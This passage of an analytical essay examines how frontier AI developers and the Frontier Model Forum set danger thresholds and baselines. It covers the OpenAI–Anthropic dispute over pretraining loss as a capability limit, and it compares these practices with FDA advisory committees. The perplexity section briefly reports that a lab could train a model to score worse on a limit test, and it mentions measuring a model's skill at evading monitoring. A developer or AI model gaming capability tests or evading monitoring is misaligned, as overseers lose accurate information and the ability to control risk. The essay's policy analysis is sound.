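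The requirement that a harm be sudden or irreversible has more effect. Suppose that overuse of chatbots cost each of a billion users $20 a year in lost skills. The total of $20 billion a year would meet the FMF's rough test for size, but the harm would probably not qualify, because it would build up slowly and people might recover by practising again. The rule is defensible because slow harms leave governments time to notice and respond, whereas a company has to prevent a sudden catastrophe before releasing its model. It is also not unique to industry, since SB 53 has a similar effect by counting only harm from a single incident.

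The suddenness rule is convenient for the companies. The harms it includes come mostly from criminals, hostile states or malfunctioning models, and nearly everyone, including the developers, wants to prevent them. Many of the harms it excludes come from ordinary customers using a product as its maker intended. A limit on dangerous biology drives away few of a developer's users, while a limit on how engaging or persuasive a chatbot may be could affect its main business. The list a conscientious expert would write is therefore quite similar to the one a company would prefer, which makes it difficult to tell from the list alone who was responsible for it.

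Membership alone does not explain which risks a forum takes up. Google, Meta and Microsoft also belong to MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose safety benchmark for chatbots covers 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. The companies will evidently discuss a wider range of harms there, which suggests that they divide topics among forums more than they refuse to discuss these harms at all. But the benchmark tests how a chatbot answers individual requests, and a chatbot could pass it while still encouraging a user to spend hours a day in conversation.

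Manipulation is a better test of the FMF's motives than addiction, because most of its members now have to assess it anyway. Five of the six firms on the FMF's board (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed the EU Code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign. The five signatories therefore need a method for the same assessment, and the FMF was set up to develop shared methods. If it opens a workstream on manipulation, its earlier silence will look like ordinary caution about a subject its members had not yet agreed on. The longer it goes without one, the harder it will be to explain the gap by severity and measurability alone.

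## Who decides what counts as dangerous

Each frontier AI developer decides for itself how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) compares the companies' methods but doesn't set the threshold for them, and the planned standards body, SAFA, has not launched. The closest precedent is in medicine, where expert panels decide how high blood pressure or cholesterol must be before it counts as a medical problem. Many of these experts have financial ties to the companies that sell the treatment.

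### Panels that redefined diseases

Lowering a diagnostic threshold can greatly increase the number of people who count as patients without any change in their health. In the 1990s, expert committees lowered the thresholds for several common conditions. *The creation of the health consumer*, an article on health regulation, puts the resulting increase in potential American cases at 14 percent for diabetes, 35 percent for high blood pressure, 42 percent for overweight and 86 percent for high cholesterol.

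Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, studied who decides what counts as a disease in the United States. They listed common conditions, drawing on the most expensive adult diseases and the drugs on which Americans spend the most. For each condition, they looked for the latest publication since 2000 in which a panel had changed the definition. They found 16 publications by 15 panels, covering 14 conditions, including asthma, depression, diabetes and high blood pressure.

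Ten of the 16 publications widened the definition of a disease, so that more people would count as having it. One narrowed the definition, and for five the effect was unclear. Some panels lowered a threshold or adopted a test that finds the disease earlier. Others created a "pre-disease" category, such as pre-hypertension for people whose blood pressure had previously counted as normal. Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms from their changes, but none assessed them rigorously.

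Fourteen of the panels published disclosures. On average, 75 percent of their members had ties to drug, device or similar companies, and members with ties had them with a median of seven companies. People with ties led 12 of the panels. The companies with the most ties to a panel nearly always sold, or were developing, a drug for the condition it was defining. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis all marketed drugs for high blood pressure, and each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created the diagnosis of pre-hypertension.

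This does not show that the ties caused the widening, because the study has no comparison group of panels without ties. The only panel that declared no relevant conflicts among its members dealt with diabetes, and the effect of its proposal was unclear. Experts without ties might well have widened ten of the 16 definitions too, since tests keep improving and specialists see patients who were diagnosed too late. Moynihan and colleagues also note this limit of their data and draw no causal conclusion.

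The study's own figures also fit poorly with the idea that more ties mean wider definitions. It gives the share of members with ties for 12 panels. The six panels with the lowest shares, between 49 and 83 percent, all proposed at least one widening. Of the six with the highest shares, between 88 and 100 percent, only two clearly did. Another of those six, the panel on anemia in kidney disease, narrowed its definition although 15 of its 17 members had ties. Twelve panels are too few to show that ties make experts cautious.

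A wider definition may also be the right one. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* points out that early diagnosis of high blood pressure leads people to change their habits or start treatment, which can improve their health. It also cautions that treating mild cases of conditions such as restless legs syndrome may do more harm than good. Moynihan and colleagues investigated only who sat on the panels, so their study doesn't show whether a panel drew the line in the right place.

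The firmest finding is that people with a financial interest routinely make up most of the members of medical guideline panels, and that advice to stop this had little effect. In 2009 and 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, urged panels to exclude such members or keep them in a minority. Among the panels that published in 2012, 76 percent of members had financial ties, compared with 74 percent before.

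### Why the incentive reverses

A drug company gains from a wide definition of disease because more people qualify for its product, whereas an AI developer usually gains from a narrow definition of danger. When a model counts as dangerous, its developer has to pay for more tests and safeguards, may have to delay the release, and will annoy some customers whose harmless requests the safeguards block. If industry influence works in AI as people suspect it works in medicine, its sign would be a threshold for danger that is too high.

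Developers sometimes have reasons to favour a broad or strict definition of danger. Calling a model dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful, which works best as publicity if the developer doesn't have to hold the model back for long. A large developer might also like a definition wide enough to catch start-ups, since this would burden its rivals, as Peltzman described in drug regulation. And after the American government froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer might reasonably accept a strict but predictable line for fear of something worse.

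These exceptions make it hard to infer a company's motives from how strict its threshold is. It is easier to see who is harmed by a mistake. A patient who receives a needless diagnosis pays for treatment and suffers its side effects, while the drug company gets a sale. When a developer sets a threshold too high, the public bears most of the extra risk, while the developer saves money on safeguards. In both cases, the people who bear the consequences are largely absent when experts set the threshold.

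The experts' interest is also more direct in AI. Most members of the medical panels were specialists who received fees or research money from companies. A developer's own staff write its safety framework, so the share with company ties is close to 100 percent, compared with 75 percent on the medical panels. Companies do consult outside experts in some fields. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, its regular meetings with biosafety experts covered thresholds, tests and safeguards. But the experts advise, and each company decides what its own framework contains.

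### From a threat scenario to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) sets out the four features that make a risk suitable for a company's framework. It also describes how the Forum's members get from a general fear to a specific threshold.

The process starts with threat modeling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity, in which analysts work out how someone could use AI to do great harm. They can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and ask how a model might contribute. Or they can start from a model's capabilities and ask how people might misuse them. The FMF recommends doing both. Developers then consult specialists, run exercises and study earlier technologies until they have a scenario that specifies how skilled the attackers are, which tasks they need help with and what other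 tools they have.

The ability that would make a threat scenario achievable becomes the capability threshold. Meta, for example, looks for abilities that are "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". One of its examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology for a biological weapons scenario.

When a model crosses this threshold, the developer examines it more closely and adds safeguards, then applies a second threshold to decide whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. The FMF calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company commit in advance to protections against an ability that no model yet has, without putting them in place too early.

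The choice of attacker has a large effect on where the first threshold falls. Suppose a new model lets an untrained person carry out a kind of cyberattack that skilled teams can already manage. The model is dangerous in a scenario about amateurs but adds almost nothing in one about skilled teams. A developer that modeled only the skilled team could follow its own procedure and conclude that the model needed no extra protection.

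The second threshold depends even more on judgement. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Anthropic requires an assessment that the safeguards are adequate. None of these standards is numerical, so the company that wants to release the model also decides what counts as sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative. AI developers have few past cases from which to estimate risk, whereas nuclear engineers can often use records of component failure rates.

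Its report also acknowledges that the acceptable level of risk is a matter of social values and democratic decision-making as well as technical skill, and calls for public discussion before anyone sets it. But in practice, each company sets that level itself when it writes its framework.

Governments have published some numbers that could help in choosing an acceptable level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The two casualty figures differ roughly twentyfold, so "catastrophic" needs a definition before a company can promise to prevent catastrophes.

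### Baselines and risk creep

A threshold for added risk also needs a baseline to measure from. A developer can use a fixed baseline, comparing every model with the world at one date, such as 2023, or a marginal baseline, comparing each model with the world on the day of its release, when rivals' models are already in use. The marginal baseline nearly always makes a new model look safer.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger in this approach "risk creep". Each model adds a small amount of risk, and no model crosses the limit by itself, but the total keeps growing. In a made-up example, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1.0 percent a year before any of these models exists. Five developers release models in turn, each a little more capable than the last, and attackers always use the best one available. Every developer has promised not to release a model that adds more than 0.5 percentage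 points to the yearly chance of an attack.

| Model | Yearly risk before release | Yearly risk after release | Added to a world with rivals' models | Added to the original world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| D | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| E | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Under the marginal baseline, all five models pass and the yearly risk triples. Each developer can accurately report that its model added only 0.4 points. Under the fixed baseline, model B fails, and its developer has to find better safeguards before releasing it.

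Suppose a sixth developer builds a model exactly as capable as E. On the marginal baseline it adds no risk, because attackers can already use E, so it needs no extra safeguards. One careless release can therefore weaken the safeguards required of later developers, as the FMF report also notes. The baseline works like the fallback that voters face in the setter model of school budgets, except that the board could not change the fallback, while developers can change the baseline by releasing models.

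A fixed baseline solves only part of the problem. If the five models were equally capable but appealed to different attackers, each could add 0.4 points of risk relative to that baseline and pass, although together they would add 2.0. Each developer measures only its own model, and nobody is responsible for adding up the risk across companies.

A serious argument for the marginal baseline is that a developer that holds back its model loses customers and hardly reduces the danger if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 will make less sense each year. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company could not keep to a fixed standard for long unless that standard were also adopted across the industry or in an international agreement.

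That last objection is a good reason for a single company to avoid the fixed baseline, but it is a weak one for a forum. If the FMF's members adopted the same fixed baseline together, none of them would lose ground to the others, and only competition from outside would remain. The FMF instead called the question open and suggested that common practice would help. In June 2025 its members were using quite different comparisons:

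| Developer | What it compared a new model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, when judging risk before safeguards |
| Google | Its own thresholds, with looser security allowed if similar models were widely available and had caused no severe harm |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including rivals' frontier models |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including downloadable models |
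| OpenAI | Its own thresholds, with safeguards open to change if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection |

Two of these companies limited how far they would follow a careless rival. OpenAI would adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the rival and to push for regulation.

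Staying ahead of the worst competitor, however, is an easy promise to keep. If safeguards run from 0 to 100, and a careful firm is at 80 and a careless one at 20, the careful firm could drop to 21 and still keep its promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is stronger, but it depends on the same choice of baseline, because once the rival's model is in circulation, a second model like it may add very little risk.

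Google went further, stating that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is frank and makes economic sense, since a safeguard at one company does little if attackers can go to another. It also means that a threshold can look like a commitment but depend on what competitors do.

The Frontier Model Forum offers one possible approach, in which developers would keep safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make the comparison possible. Sharing would help, because a company cannot match standards it cannot see. But it would not stop risk creep, since in the five-model example the risk would triple even if every developer had identical safeguards.

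### The dispute over perplexity

Capability thresholds require a separate scenario for each danger. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no scenario. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026, in German) points out that nobody had said how to measure the speed.

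Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, up to p_N, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. With a probability of one quarter each time, the perplexity is 4. Lower is better. Developers usually report L, the logarithm.

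OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss on this code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in loss can accompany very large changes in ability.

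Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of agreed limits on how far AI may outgrow human ability, with safeguards required before each step.

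Loss has advantages as a yardstick. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures progress that a cap on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, the non-profit evaluator, who thinks loss is much better than computing power alone for this purpose, because labs are speeding up largely by getting more out of each unit of computation. Publishing the figures also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its competitors can now see more clearly where it stands.

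Recent trends in pretraining loss suggest that any limit on it would need to be decided early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits a trend to OpenAI's published losses, excluding its internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward. A limit set 0.05 below today's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate. At the new rate it would take about four months, less time than the labs have so far needed to set up SAFA.

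On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

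| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) includes the example of a limit placed between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong objection to using loss as the only measure. But Pachocki had also mentioned other measurements, so OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than the exchange suggests.

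The second problem Kaplan raises is cheating. A lab could train a model so that its loss looks worse while the finished model is just as strong, and 凤凰网 reports his view that this would cost almost nothing. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and testers have learned to watch for inflated ones. Under a limit, developers would want low scores instead, and a test of raw ability is easy to fail on purpose.

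The third problem is that a cap on pretraining would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

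These objections are persuasive, but outsiders cannot check the numbers behind them. OpenAI measured loss on its private code, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's own index. Kaplan points out that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each lab tests on its own codebase. If a model had a loss of 0.80 on the first lab's repetitive code and 0.95 on the second lab's code, a common limit of 0.85 would stop the model at the first lab and allow it at the second.

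An outside body could fix this by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every lab's pretrained model on it. The labs would have to give that body access to unreleased models, which neither of OpenAI's essays provides for. According to The Rupture Brief, the essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators who would work inside the labs. A lab that scored itself would also judge whether its own monitoring had reached the milestone, so it could both apply and lift the limit.

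The exchange had one clear benefit. OpenAI published its proposal with data, and within two weeks a rival with the knowledge and motive to find its faults had done so in public. A forum that publishes only what its members agree on would probably have hidden the disagreement. But both sides were developers, and they argued more about which measure to use than about who should apply it.

### What an audit is

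The accord six companies signed at the White House in September depends on two terms it does not define, "external auditor" and "independent". On 4 December 2026, the day after the companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors, the FMF formed a technical committee to define terms such as "audit" and "independent assessment".

A company could satisfy a promise to hire an external auditor with very different audits, depending on how the terms are defined. In a narrow audit, an accountant or consultant reads the company's documents and confirms that its staff followed its procedures. In a wide one, the auditor tests the models, sees incident records and can report that the procedures themselves are too weak. "Independent" could mean only that the auditor is a separate company, or it could also limit how much of the auditor's income comes from the developer.

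Developers again save money if the definition is narrow, but here another industry gains if it is wide. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) describes a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Her firm would get more business if the definition required accreditation, much as drug companies do when the definition of high blood pressure is widened. Her question is still a good one, and a committee that included audit firms as well as developers would at least have members with opposing interests.

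The FMF's board and the accord's signatories only partly overlap. If the committee's membership resembles the board's, two companies with no obligations under the accord will help decide what it requires, and two with obligations will not. The FMF's new severity scale for failures of cyber safeguards raises a similar question, since the companies whose safeguards might fail wrote the first version.

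A shared definition would still be better than six private ones, because buyers and officials could compare the results. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, which leaves the committee less than four weeks. Unless it works unusually fast, the first auditors will start under contracts that use each company's own definition of an audit.

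## Who is chosen to advise, and what they are asked

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decisions match its expert committees' recommendations about 88 percent of the time. That figure may overstate the committees' influence, because the FDA also decides whether a committee meets, who sits on it and what it votes on. Researchers have found that members with ties to drug companies vote slightly more favourably than others, but that these ties rarely change a result. The agency's own choices probably matter more, though nobody has measured their effect nearly as well. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) makes similar choices about the outside experts in its working groups, and its annual report gives few details about how.

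### How the FDA runs a committee

The FDA has about 30 committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or opioids. When a company applies to sell a drug, the agency can ask the relevant committee for advice or decide on its own. If it calls a meeting, the company usually presents its case, and members of the public can attend and speak.

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how committee members are chosen. Standing members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. The FDA generally asks the public for nominations, but the health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly. The two committees that deal with opioids each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each may also have an industry representative, who cannot vote and is not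 subject to the conflict-of-interest rules.

Before each meeting, FDA advisory committee members fill in a confidential form about investments, grants and jobs that bear on the topic, including those of their spouses and children. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member or grant a waiver, but only if the interest is too small to matter or the committee's need for the person outweighs the conflict. The FDA has to publish the details of the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It can also admit members whose relationships might raise doubts about their impartiality, but officials told GAO that ethics rules generally prevent them from publishing the details of those cases.

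GAO examined the 17 meetings that the opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting, or roughly 490 invitations in all. The FDA's review led to 15 exclusions, one financial waiver and seven authorizations for members whose impartiality might be questioned. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these decisions were right, because the FDA has not finished the guidance on financial conflicts that a law required more than 13 years ago.

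The FDA then writes the questions. The members discuss them in public and usually vote, and the agency makes its own decision.

### How members with company ties vote

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Voters declared conflicts in 28 percent of their appearances, most often consulting work or investments. Nearly a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000. The FDA excluded committee members in only about 1 percent of cases.

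To see whether conflicts affected results, Lurie and colleagues recounted the yes-or-no votes on particular products from 76 meetings, leaving out the conflicted voters. This made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. The other meetings had no conflicts to remove. The typical shift was about three votes, but it never turned a majority for the drug into one against it, or the reverse.

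Individual voters with any conflict of interest were 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to support the drug. Lurie and colleagues describe this as a 10 percent greater chance that the meeting would favour the drug, but the figure compares voters, so it does not measure the effect on meetings. The effect came from people with ties to the drug's competitors, who were 20 percent more likely to support it, although one might expect them to be less likely. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with any tie to industry may be friendlier to it in general. They could conclude little about ties to the drug's own maker, because only 11 meetings had both such ties and a divided vote.

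By contrast, a 2005 meeting considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which had raised safety concerns. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for the others. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place after the period Lurie and colleagues studied, and they would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general meeting, not one about specific products. The FDA's 2002 disclosure rules covered only product meetings, and at general meetings 60 percent of declared conflicts came with no details.

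*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers far more votes, with 15,739 cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial interests only in the company that made the drug were more likely to support it than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If an untied member had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the maker would have had about a 69 percent chance. Members with interests in both the maker and its competitors voted much like those without ties (odds ratio 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

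The largest difference was among members who had served on advisory boards for the maker alone. Their odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the same 60 percent to about 88 percent. The odds ratio does not show whether a seat on a company's board makes people more sympathetic to its drug or the company chooses people who already are.

### What the FDA does with the votes

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and compares the committees' votes with the agency's later decisions. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88 percent) of the 298 votes that could be compared. It approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees supported, typically within about two and a half months, and a third of those they voted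 against, typically after about two years.

These figures somewhat understate how often the FDA went on to approve a drug that a committee had turned down. Committees voted against new drugs 66 times. In six of these cases, the FDA called a second meeting, the committee changed its mind, and the FDA approved the drug. Daval and colleagues counted only the later vote, so all six appear as agreement. The FDA approved another 20 drugs without a later yes vote, so 26 of the 66 were eventually approved. New trial results may well have justified many of these approvals, but the FDA decided whether to ask the committee to review those results, and it usually did not.

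The high rate of agreement does not prove that committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may convince the agency, that they may predict what it was already going to do, or that the agency may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. The second possibility is another case of anticipated reactions.

Meanwhile the FDA asked for advice less often. Its committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, and meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 to eight. Daval and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but 6 percent in 2021. Meetings take a lot of work, and the pandemic may have disrupted some, although the FDA could hold them online.

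### Why the question can matter more than the votes

Ties can have a small effect on votes even when everything that comes before the vote has a large effect. Suppose four members of a 12-person committee have ties. If each of the other members has a 60 percent chance of supporting a drug, and tied members are 10 percent more likely to support it, each tied member has a 66 percent chance. On average, the ties add about a quarter of one vote, which can only decide a very close result.

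Now suppose that nobody on the committee has any ties. Four members think the drug works well enough to approve. Five think it probably helps but want to see the end of a trial that is still running. Three think it does not work. The result depends on which question the FDA asks:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence suggest that the drug has some benefit? | 9 | 3 |
| Should the FDA approve the drug now? | 4 | 8 |
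| Should approval wait for the trial to finish? | 8 | 4 |

An agency that wanted to approve the drug could ask the first question and announce that its advisers had backed it by nine to three. No member would have changed their mind or broken a rule, and a study of conflicts of interest would find none.

Real committees have answered questions like the third one. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, members voted that approval should "be delayed" until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both before then. For a new use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, the FDA waited for the trial but did not ask the committee about the results. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of similar questions varied a great deal and recommended research on how this affects votes. Wording plausibly affects votes, and probably by a lot in some cases, but nobody knows the typical size of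 the effect.

The FDA can also narrow the question it puts to a committee. In July 2026 a committee considered deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. According to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patient organisation, the FDA asked whether there was substantial evidence that the therapy worked against heart disease in Duchenne patients. Three members voted yes and nine voted no. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, notes that the agency did not ask directly about the broader effect on skeletal muscle.

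The FDA also chose which analysis of the trial to show the committee before it voted. Capricor had changed its main measure and some of its methods after the last patient's last visit, so the agency used an earlier version of the company's statistical plan and found no statistically significant effect. That caution was reasonable, because changing methods so late makes it easier to find a benefit that isn't there. Capricor replied that it had sent the FDA the revised plans and that nobody had objected at the time.

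An agency limits outside advice most by not holding a meeting. A few months after the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the agency authorized it without asking the committee again. The decline in committee meetings has a similar effect across many drugs. If the FDA approved 50 new drugs in a year and committees reviewed 6 percent of them, they would vote on three. Removing every conflict of interest from the committees would not affect the other 47. This resembles the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described, although the FDA still decides on each drug and only the public argument disappears.

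### Committees since 2025

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates could no longer serve as official members of its advisory committees where the law allowed the FDA to exclude them. According to the FDA's press release, these employees could still attend and present their views, and could be members in rare cases, such as when no one else had the necessary expertise.

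The limit probably affects results less than it seems to, since industry representatives on the drug committees have generally had no vote. The consultants and investors whom Lurie and Pham-Kanter studied did vote, and the older system of forms and waivers still applies to them. The announcement also promised a larger role for patients and carers, who may have ties of a different kind. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives who are active in groups that drug companies fund.

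Soon the FDA was convening few advisory committees. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said it "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee discussed two AstraZeneca drugs.

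In this period the FDA also heard from other outsiders through "expert panels", which its officials regard as different from advisory committees and exempt from the law that governs them. RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate* describes one on hormone therapy for menopause. Makary said the panel was the basis for the FDA's request to remove the strongest warnings from these products, although the agency had asked the panel no questions. Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim question whether replacing committees with such panels is lawful.

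Makary resigned in May 2026, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, brought the committees back. On 30 July, the day after the deramiocel vote, a panel voted 10 to 3 in favor of RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice. The second part of FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* reports that the FDA approved RP1 a week later. The two votes went opposite ways, which is some evidence that the FDA had not simply chosen friendly panels. But the cell and gene therapy committee that considered both products had only four standing members that month, so the FDA had to fill the other seats for those meetings. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* notes that the agency did not have to name the members until two days before the meetings.

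Another panel that month shows how much the choice of members can matter. It advised the FDA on whether pharmacies could make seven peptides to order, which is not the same as approving them as drugs. Peptides are small protein-like substances that many Americans inject without much evidence that they work. The panel had three voting members before the FDA expanded it, according to DLA Piper (2026). PBS's *Watch live day 2 of FDA advisory panel meeting to consider use* reports that at least seven members had financial ties to the peptide business, including people who owned clinics that sell peptides. AJMC (2026) describes eight new members as aligned with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s views on deregulation, and says most had ties to such businesses. FDA staff opposed all seven substances (DLA Piper, 2026), but the panel supported six.

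Members from universities mostly voted against the peptides, so a committee with more of them might well have reached a different result. Twenty years earlier, Peter Lurie and colleagues recounted committee votes without the conflicted members and found that no result changed, but those committees probably had a broader mix to begin with. Studies of voting under a fairly ordinary selection process cannot show what happens when the convenor appoints people whose views it already knows. Lurie, who now heads an advocacy group, said of the peptide panel in HealthDay's *FDA scientists warn against expanded peptide access as Kennedy reshapes advisory panel* that a "reputable" panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the vote.

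The revival of the committees may not last. On 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas, who is leaving the FDA (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The new leadership is not obliged to call as many meetings as Diamantas did.

### Outside experts in AI working groups

The Frontier Model Forum's closest equivalent of these committees is its biosafety working group, which includes outside experts. One of the briefs it informed, from May 2025, covers when a model's biological abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards.

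The FMF's annual report names the six board members and the ten speakers at a public event in Paris, but not the outside biosafety experts. It also does not state who chose the experts, what ties they had to developers, who wrote the questions or whether anyone disagreed with the briefs. An annual report is not the obvious place for such details, so their absence does not show that the FMF keeps them secret. The FMF has published some views that could embarrass its members, such as the nuclear experts' doubts about the developers' role.

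| Step | FDA drug committee | FMF biosafety working group |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the meeting | The FDA, when it chooses | The FMF, bi-monthly |
| Choosing experts | Public nominations, plus direct appointments | No procedure in the annual report |
| Ties to companies | Confidential form; the FDA publishes waivers | Not in the annual report |
| Questions | The FDA writes them and asks them in public | Topics are public, but not specific questions |
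| Disagreement | Vote counts and transcripts | Briefs report findings; no vote counts in the annual report |
| Final decision | The FDA | Each company, for its own framework |

The FMF's members sell the models that their thresholds would restrict, whereas the FDA does not sell drugs, so an FMF working group is closer to a drug company's own advisory board than to an FDA committee. Companies have good reasons to ask outsiders for advice, and the FMF does not present its working groups as independent regulators. The May 2025 brief describes an emerging "industry consensus", which is an honest label. It would be a problem if officials or journalists later treated that consensus as the independent judgement of biosafety experts. Readers could tell the difference more easily if the FMF listed the experts and reported how many of them agreed.

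The wording of questions also matters. An expert might agree that a model which can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus needs extra safeguards, and also think that no company should release such a model, or that someone other than its developer should judge whether the safeguards work. If the working group discusses only where to put the threshold and which safeguards to add, the expert can agree with everything in the brief even though it leaves out those other views. The FMF lists the group's topics as threat scenarios, tests, thresholds and safeguards. This does not rule out wider questions, but all four topics concern how companies should manage the risk.

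### When nearly every expert has worked with a developer

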